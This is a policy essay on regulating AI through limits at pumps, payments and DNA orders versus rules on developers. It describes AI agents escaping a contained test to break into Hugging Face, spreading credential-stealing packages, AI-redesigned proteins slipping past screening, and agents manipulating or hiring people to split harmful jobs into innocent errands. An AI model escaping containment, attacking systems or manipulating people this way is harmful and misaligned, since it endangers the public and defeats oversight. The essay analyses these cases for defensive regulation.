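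A legislature could add such connections to the list, but it would have to specify which laboratories it meant, because every software company tests programs on networked computers. The natural choice is laboratories that test models capable of serious cyberattacks, which would make the rule model-based.

Supporters of gates can fairly reply that Hugging Face was also a gatekeeper, and that better protection would have kept the agents out. But that reasoning would make every company with a server on the internet a point of regulation, and would make the victim responsible for containing an experiment it had not heard of. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident, and OpenAI has tightened its internal controls, so both have treated the developer as the place to act.

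OpenAI's test was one of several that went wrong that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means.

### Why the law may not require a report

A regulator who keeps a list of levers needs to hear about such incidents because they show which systems models can reach. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why the break-in at Hugging Face may not count as one.

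The act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits what the agents did. But "property" seems to mean physical objects here, because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, before they added rules on general-purpose models. The agents damaged no physical objects, so on this reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

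The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. One example in the guidelines is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a breach can qualify whether the model is the attacker or the target. That reading is sensible because the duty exists to tell regulators about dangerous models, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

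It is also unclear whether the act applied to these models. It broadly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. The agents chiefly responsible ran on an internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, after the incident had begun. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident under the act, including the internal model's part. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes the opposite, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

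LawAI's view fits the purpose of the law better, but a company that didn't want to report could make a reasonable argument from the text. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. If only internal models had been involved in July, the case for a duty to report would have been even weaker.

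American state laws have a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena find that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to evade controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer can hardly know that before the investigation that the report is supposed to prompt. LawAI would instead have California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed. This would also suit a regulator of the points where software controls physical or institutional systems, since it could learn that models had found a new route to them in time to restrict it.

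### Orders for DNA

A model can also get past a gate without breaking into anything, by producing a dangerous request that the gate does not flag. Companies that make DNA to order are the best-studied case. Many of them use software to compare each order with known toxins and disease agents, and they refuse or investigate a match. The screening software is the gate between an order and the physical DNA the company would make.

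Wittmann and colleagues tested biosecurity screening tools in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, which the screening tools did not reliably flag. They warned the tools' suppliers before publishing. After updates, the tools caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they don't know how many of the variants would have been toxic.

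The study partly supports the proposal. The DNA companies were the right place for screening, and they could improve it without the cooperation of anyone who makes AI models. But the screening had been adequate only against known dangerous proteins, and progress in a technology the companies don't control made it inadequate. A legal duty to screen would also have to require companies to keep the screening current and test it regularly against the newest design tools.

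By the end of 2025, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law in force that made every supplier screen every order. A 2024 US federal framework told government-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and an executive order of May 2025 called for its revision. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act. Without a law that covers every supplier, screening lacks complete mediation, because the companies that screen check only their own orders.

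### The mathematics behind digital gates

Many gates depend on cryptography to tell one sender from another. In the signed mandate example, the bank uses a public key to check that the firm's accountant, and not the agent, set the spending limit. A plant's controller may use the same kind of check to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer. Someone who can forge a signature can get instructions past a gate that is working as designed.

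Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have not named any algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

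Official assessments of the flaws are harder to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, speaking on its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement by three federal bodies, including the same agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack is difficult today but would be very damaging once someone else worked out how to do it. Since nobody has named the algorithm, the owner of a gate can't check whether the gate is affected and has to plan as if it might be.

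A flaw of this sort is worse for a system of many gates than a fault in one manufacturer's equipment, because banks, plants and software suppliers may all rely on the same algorithm. Limits that don't depend on a signature would still work. If the bank has its own cap of 5,000 dollars per payment, for example, a forged mandate can't exceed it. Owners should therefore keep some limits that apply even to commands with valid credentials.

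The companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. For now, these controls on models protect systems whose owners have not had time to replace the cryptography, but they may not do so for long. The statement supports faster migration because American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

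### Patches and proofs

AI can help secure these control points as well as attack them. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports, citing NCSC head Richard Horne, that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) reports that the British government has also used advanced models to look for unknown flaws in its own public code.

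Evidence from real attacks gives this reply some support. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Installing updates and restricting access would presumably have stopped many of these attacks. However, the attackers of autumn 2026 were mostly using cheap open models. GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research on Zero Energy, so these precautions may be less effective once models like it are widely available.

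A repair also protects nobody until the owner installs it. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An office can follow that advice, but a chemical plant that updates its controllers only during an annual shutdown leaves each flaw open for an average of six months after the manufacturer publishes the repair. During that time, a capable model may be able to use the published repair to locate the flaw. Finding flaws faster can therefore put such a plant at greater risk until it installs the repairs.

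For some software, mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in advance. Such proofs have taken a lot of work. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write proofs that a computer checks, which should reduce the work required.

Gates are good candidates for formal proof, because a rule such as a dose limit needs very little code. If proofs become easy enough to produce, a regulator could reasonably ask the maker of a safety controller to prove that no message from the network can change the limit.

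The proofs cover only the properties someone has stated, under the conditions they assumed. A proof might show, for instance, that no message up to a fixed size can crash a controller's program with a memory error, but it would not cover longer messages. A proof about the controller's code also would not have corrected the setup error on Zero Energy or stopped an engineer from leaving a password in a shared folder.

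### Levers that can be disconnected

Physical isolation is the oldest reply to the objection and, where possible, the best, because a model can't send a command without a connection to carry it. With the one-way link that the CISA-led guidance prefers, an intruder in the water company's office network could see the plant's data but not operate the pump, and a person would have to walk to the controller to change the dose limit.

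The plant could also limit the pump mechanically. If it treats up to 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour, a dose of 4 milligrams per litre (4 grams per cubic metre) never requires more than 4 kilograms of chlorine an hour, so the plant could buy a pump that can't deliver more than that. A model couldn't remove this limit by rewriting code, but the limit is cruder than the one in the PLC. At night, when the flow drops to 500 cubic metres an hour, the same pump at full speed would give 8 milligrams per litre, twice the permitted maximum, though a much larger pump could exceed the maximum by far more.

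Owners give up isolation because of its costs. One engineer may look after a dozen small plants from her laptop, and if she had to drive to each of them, the company would need more engineers. A legislature that wants isolation may have to pay small towns for it, and inspectors would have to look for modems that somebody installed to avoid the drive.

Banks, DNA suppliers, software-sharing platforms and government offices that take applications online can't use this defence, because they have to accept instructions from outside. The owners of these systems have to assume that some commands will come from a model that has obtained valid credentials. Caps and delays still reduce the damage. Confirmation through a separate device also helps, provided the model has not gained access to that device too.

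Caps work less well on information than on money. If a company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy a 2,000-gigabyte model, which gives the company a reasonable chance of noticing. But a list of every employee's password would fit in one email. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, while a company can't undo the leak of a password. It can only try to change the password before someone uses it.

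Rules on gates could therefore provide most of the protection for pumps, reactors and other machinery that can work without outside commands. Banks and online services need gates too, but how well they work there depends much more on which models are in circulation and who can use them. Even for machinery, time is short. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and an operator that replaces its controllers every fifteen years will have replaced only about one in eight of them by then.

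## AI that acts through people

If a water plant disconnects its chlorine pump from every network, someone has to walk to the controller to change the dose. A model can still change the dose if it can influence that person. She may be following the model's recommendation, or a message may have convinced her that the water is contaminated. She may also be a stranger whom an AI agent found online and paid to do it. In each case, the controller receives an ordinary command from a person at the controls.

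The PLC's limit of 4 milligrams per litre still holds when an AI acts through a person, because it applies to people as well as software. The AI's influence matters more where a person's judgement is the only gate, as with many loans, prescriptions and air strikes. That influence can also change the gates themselves, since an engineer with permission to raise the pump's limit might do so on a model's bad advice.

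### The approver

Many laws on government algorithms rely on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills and official documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifting the blame to the junior official who approved the result.

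An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official approve the software's decisions without reviewing them. The judges in the SCHUFA case tried to close this gap. Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrule algorithms, but frequently to detain people the algorithm would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A regulator who measured oversight by how often judges disagreed with the software would miss these problems.

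Experiments in medicine have measured how much a wrong suggestion from AI can affect a doctor's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

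Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, the experts still misread more than half of the scans. The experiment used invented suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. A product that was wrong once in a hundred scans would mislead radiologists less often, though it would also give them less reason to check.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar effect in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, and wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been without any. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that adding explanations doesn't consistently solve this and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. That is a problem for the American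 rule that exempts some medical software because a doctor can review the basis for its recommendation.

Some evidence favors human oversight. Green cites an evaluation of a child-protection algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He would let an agency rely on human oversight if, before using an algorithm, it justified the algorithm in writing, supplied evidence that people could supervise it effectively, and won public approval. The agency couldn't use an untrustworthy algorithm even with a person in charge. This rule is sensible, but it requires someone to judge the algorithm, which regulation at actuation points was supposed to avoid.

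### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

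The causes are in dispute, and by late November the Pentagon hadn't released its findings. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the unreleased review pointed to cuts in the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Its headline goes further than the reported findings, which include the AI system as only one of several causes. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) identifies the basic problem as an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

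Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

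All these statements could be true at once. The software may have worked as designed on an old record, and an officer may then have approved the target after looking at the same record. If so, the officer did approve the target but couldn't have caught the mistake, having no evidence that the building was a school.

The officer may also have had very little time. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many officers can work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets well before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thought checking the answer afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

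Militaries made such mistakes before AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. However, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy. AI may not have caused the rise in civilian deaths, because a military that strikes more targets may kill more civilians with any method.

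A software gate could have required better evidence, for example by blocking any target without an image from the past week, since a computer can easily check a date. Someone would still have to look at the image and recognise a school, preferably someone who hadn't seen the recommendation.

### The persuaded

Someone who approves an AI's recommendations at least knows that they came from a machine and that her job is to check them. But an AI can try to persuade anyone, including people nobody has warned. Most of the evidence on how well AI persuades is about political opinions.

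The largest experiments appear in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

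Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. A month after participants talked to one of the models, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The more persuasive methods also tended to produce more falsehoods. Across all conversations, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling another model to invent information made it no more convincing. A filter that blocked false claims would therefore leave much of the persuasive power intact.

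Controls on the best commercial models would also leave much of AI's persuasive effect in place. The researchers had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second program chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model's.

A ten-point shift on an agreement scale measures a change in opinion, not how many more people would act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested actions directly with 14,779 British adults. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced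 the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects didn't differ reliably from zero in either experiment (0.05 in the first and 0.18 in the second). Telling the model to use factual arguments worked well on opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tested.

Most of the effect on signatures came from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions moved mainly among those who didn't. If the same holds in a workplace, a persuader might do better with an engineer who already thinks the chlorine limit is too low than with one who has no view. But signing a petition takes almost no effort and carries little risk. When the researchers asked people to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and even this effect depended partly on a single petition. An engineer who overrides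 a safety limit may lose her job, so the figure of 19.7 points is weak evidence of how easily she could be persuaded.

The participants were also paid to talk to the models, which people may not want to do in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

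The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to discuss a basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40 per cent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned one. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies.

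That conclusion is reassuring about elections, but it may not apply to people who operate physical or institutional systems at work. The water plant operator has to read the model's recommendations about chlorine because that is her job. An employee will also read an urgent message that seems to come from her manager. A thief may need to persuade only one person, whereas a campaign has to move thousands of votes. Suppose a message persuades 1 employee in 200 to give away a password, an effect too small to detect in an opinion survey. If 1,000 employees receive the message and respond independently, the chance that at least one gives away a password is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent.

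### The hired

An AI agent with money can pay people to act for it without persuading them that its cause is right. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count.

Signing up doesn't guarantee work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who tried the site soon after it opened says he "didn't make a single cent". The company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics firms, and a laundromat that an AI manages. It presents these partly as a way to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. JURIST notes that the agents usually work for a company or a developer, so there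 is normally somebody to hold responsible.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has let AI agents recruit staff. At a café it runs, the lead agent posted job advertisements, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). At its shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Luna also handles stock, prices and suppliers, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

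People still provided much of what made this possible. The founders signed the shop's lease and gave Luna 100,000 dollars and a company credit card. Luna chose the two workers, but they are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, and their contracts are valid only because a company with human directors backs them. The experiment shows that an agent can run a recruitment process from start to finish, but it provides less evidence about whether an agent could do so without using someone else's legal identity.

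All this work was harmless, and the workers knew what they were doing. It would be more worrying if an agent divided a harmful job into errands that look innocent. One person might photograph a building, another collect a parcel, and a third plug in a device he believes is a replacement modem. None of them would have a reason to refuse. Criminals already recruit people this way to move stolen money through the recruits' bank accounts, often by advertising for a "payments assistant".

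Gates still help, because an agent has to pay the people it hires. An agent with a signed mandate to pay three named suppliers can't pay a stranger on RentAHuman, but one free to spend 25,000 dollars as it likes could buy 1,000 hours of work at 25 dollars an hour. Payment limits therefore restrict what an agent can do in the physical world as well as how much money it can lose, though the bank that sets them may not realise this. The limits fail if the agent has money outside the bank, such as stolen cryptocurrency.

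A locked door keeps a stranger hired by an AI away from a pump, just as it does any other stranger. Hired people are more useful to an AI for things that any member of the public can do, such as opening an account, posting a package or buying a chemical in a shop. The shop's sales rules are then the last check, and they work only if the cashier would refuse that purchase whoever the buyer was.

### Two signatures, a day's wait and a second meter

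Supporters of gates can reasonably reply that swindlers were talking clerks into sending money long before language models existed, and that companies and courts already know how to deal with such fraud. The clerk can lose her job, the swindler can go to prison, and the bank can phone the customer before releasing a large payment. On this view, AI adds nothing that requires a rule on models.

But AI can persuade people on a much larger scale. A swindler can hold perhaps 50 phone conversations a day, while software can hold thousands at once and remember every detail of each. Swindlers may also need less skill, if the finding in the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) applies to fraud as well as to debate. The threat of punishment has little effect on people who don't know they are doing wrong, such as a clerk who believes she is helping her manager or a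 courier who believes he is delivering a modem. If a person deceived them, courts can punish that person, but if an AI agent did so without instructions from its deployer, it may be hard to find anyone who intended the crime. The main remedy is then compensation from the deployer.

Companies can make persuasion harder by reducing the number of people who can do damage. Suppose that only ten of the 1,000 employees can approve a change to a safety limit, and that the message again works on 1 in 200. The chance that at least one of the ten gives in is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 per cent. If any change needs two of them, the chance that at least two give in is

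1 − 0.995¹⁰ − 10 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹ ≈ 0.11 per cent

or about 1 in 900. The company has cut the risk from near certainty without knowing anything about the model behind the message.

The calculation assumes that the two people decide independently. But a persuader can tell the second that the first has already agreed, and two people who look at the same misleading screen may make the same mistake. The second signature then has the same weakness as a second safety channel that shares a fault with the first. Suppose that half of the model's wrong recommendations to the water plant operator are so plausible that anyone would accept them, and that a careful person accepts one in five of the rest. The operator then accepts 60 per cent of all the wrong ones. If a second operator judged them independently, only 36 per cent would get past both. Instead, 52 per cent would, because both operators would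 accept all of the plausible half and one in 25 of the others.

A second source of evidence would do more good than a second person reviewing the same evidence. If the second operator tests the water with a hand-held meter before she sees the recommendation, a dirty sensor in the plant no longer misleads both operators. In target selection, a second analyst with the same old record would probably have approved the school, but one with a recent photograph might not have.

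A rule that large payments to new payees must wait 24 hours gives the company time to phone the supplier on a number it already had. Waiting achieves much less by itself. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than a third of the change in opinion remained after a month, so a clerk convinced by a message on Monday will probably still believe it on Tuesday. Regulators should therefore ask what a company does during the delay.

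These procedures take time, and staff look for ways around them when they apply too often. They can also become a formality, like the warnings that Citigroup's trader could dismiss without reading. A plant can't send someone to dip a meter before every small adjustment, but it could require that check when the dose is about to change by more than a fifth in an hour. Changes to the limit itself are rarer and more serious, so they could need two signatures as well.

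Delay may also be impossible when an officer has to stop an incoming missile and can't wait a day. A deceiver would invent this kind of emergency, because the argument for acting quickly is strongest there. But most targets in a planned opening strike, including a school building, are stationary, so a strike on them can be delayed.

### A filter on conversation

A legislature worried about persuasion could put the gate earlier, between the model and its user, and require it to block manipulative messages. Unlike a dose limit, such a filter would restrict expression directly, since whoever writes its rules would decide which arguments people may read. US courts are usually very suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content.

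*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, because she blamed her teenage son's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot modelled on *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. It compared them to the lines of video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

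Garcia replied that output isn't speech unless a human meant to express something by it. According to the National Constitution Center, she relied on a case about Blackie, a talking cat. The court in that case saw no need for Blackie's owners to assert his right to free speech because "Blackie can clearly speak for himself". The company called the comparison misplaced.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. But she held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the output. That may matter more for regulators, because even if a model has no right to speak, an adult who wants to read its arguments can object when the government blocks them.

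The ruling came before any trial and doesn't bind other district judges. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's treatment of the First Amendment cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case has since reportedly settled (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*), so an appeal court is unlikely to review it. Her opinion supports lawsuits over the design of a chatbot that has hurt someone, which is different from supporting a law that makes every developer filter conversations in advance.

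Narrower rules are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that California now requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit the sexually explicit material that minors see. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or an offer to pay someone for a crime, so a legislature could forbid RentAHuman to carry ads offering to pay for burglary without deciding whether an AI agent counts as a speaker.

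Even without constitutional limits, a general filter on manipulation would have trouble telling good messages from bad ones. The message "The reservoir may be contaminated, so raise the dose now" could save a town or poison it, and someone would have to test the water to find out which. If a message is meant to get an operator to turn up a pump, a limit on the pump is easier to defend in court and more likely to work, because it holds even if the operator believes the message.

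That option exists only when the persuasion leads someone to use a system that can be restricted. Votes have real effects, but no democracy could make people explain what convinced them before letting them vote. In *Garcia*, the harm that the mother described came from the conversations themselves, so it could have been prevented only through the chatbot, the company that designed it or the people around her son.

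## What rules on models and developers add

Rules on models and developers apply before anyone connects a model to anything, so they can deal with harm that comes from a conversation and with a model that is still in a laboratory. A gate on a pump or a bank account can't prevent the first or contain the second. Such rules also involve far fewer parties. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the forefront of AI development, while the country has about 50,000 community water systems.

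### The company as the target

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan sketched a rule for the Carnegie Endowment that would place special duties on any company that spends more than a billion dollars a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They think models are a poor target for regulation because nobody has found a measurable property that reliably identifies the dangerous ones. Most proposals use the number of calculations used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by doing more computing after each question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly below the threshold.

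Thresholds based on training compute are difficult to apply. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, someone has to decide whether the lost computation counts. A company might also use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train an equally capable successor that stays under the threshold. A rule triggered by dangerous behaviour would avoid the need to measure compute, but developers could escape regulation by not looking for the behaviour.

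A rule on the company can cover dangers that don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's monitoring. The danger might also come from combining two of the company's models, a capable agent with no secret knowledge about pathogens and a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. It makes more sense to regulate drugs one by one, because a pill doesn't change in this way after it leaves the factory.

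They also argue that use-based rules can burden more people than rules on developers. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

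This is a good objection to the Texas bill but a weaker one to gates, because showing someone an advertisement doesn't operate a pump or move money. The number of people affected is still a problem. If a gate cost 20,000 dollars per water system, an invented but modest figure, equipping 50,000 systems would cost a billion dollars. That is about the annual spending at which a single developer would come under the Carnegie proposal.

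Companies might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms involved. They admit that they have no "very good answer" to a world in which small developers can build dangerous models too. In that case they would support, among other measures, a huge investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would include gates. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies the rule would cover.

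### Regulating what goes into AI

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht proposes shifting regulation from the effects of AI to its inputs, meaning the companies that build it and the control of data, computing power and models. He argues that the knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, and that rules addressing one harm at a time leave no way to weigh that harm against the benefits. Responsibility also becomes unclear when one agent works for many people on vague instructions.

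Product rules can also miss gradual harms. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, so an official approving each product separately would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

Gates avoid trade-offs better than most product rules do, because a dose limit on a chlorine pump doesn't make an AI tutor less useful. They don't help with the gradual harms. Leicht accepts that his approach would leave some preventable harms in place, including scams, but a legislature could adopt his rules on developers and also cap payments to new payees to reduce scams. His case is most persuasive for models used inside the companies that make them, because product rules don't apply until there is a product.

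### What the new laws require

California passed its law on frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. Illinois followed with a similar law in July 2026. The Illinois law and New York's amended RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. Whether a duty applies under the three laws depends on both the model and the company, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The calculation count includes later training, which answers part of the objection about o1, but excludes the computing a model does when someone asks it a question.

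These companies have to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the details:

| Law | Training threshold | Deadline for incident reports | Outside evaluation |
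|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10²⁶ | 15 days | Optional, but the company must say whether it used any |
| New York | 10²⁶ | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | 15 days | Yearly audits |
| European Union | 10²⁵ | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The lower threshold covers many more models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10²⁶ and around fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out.

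The states set a high threshold for catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. If a model broke into a water plant and poisoned 40 people, the harm would fall below that threshold.

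New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but dropped it in later negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and test whether a company has followed its own framework, so a developer with a cautious framework could fail an audit that a developer with a lax one would pass. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which companies must disclose their risks but the state doesn't judge whether the product is good. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

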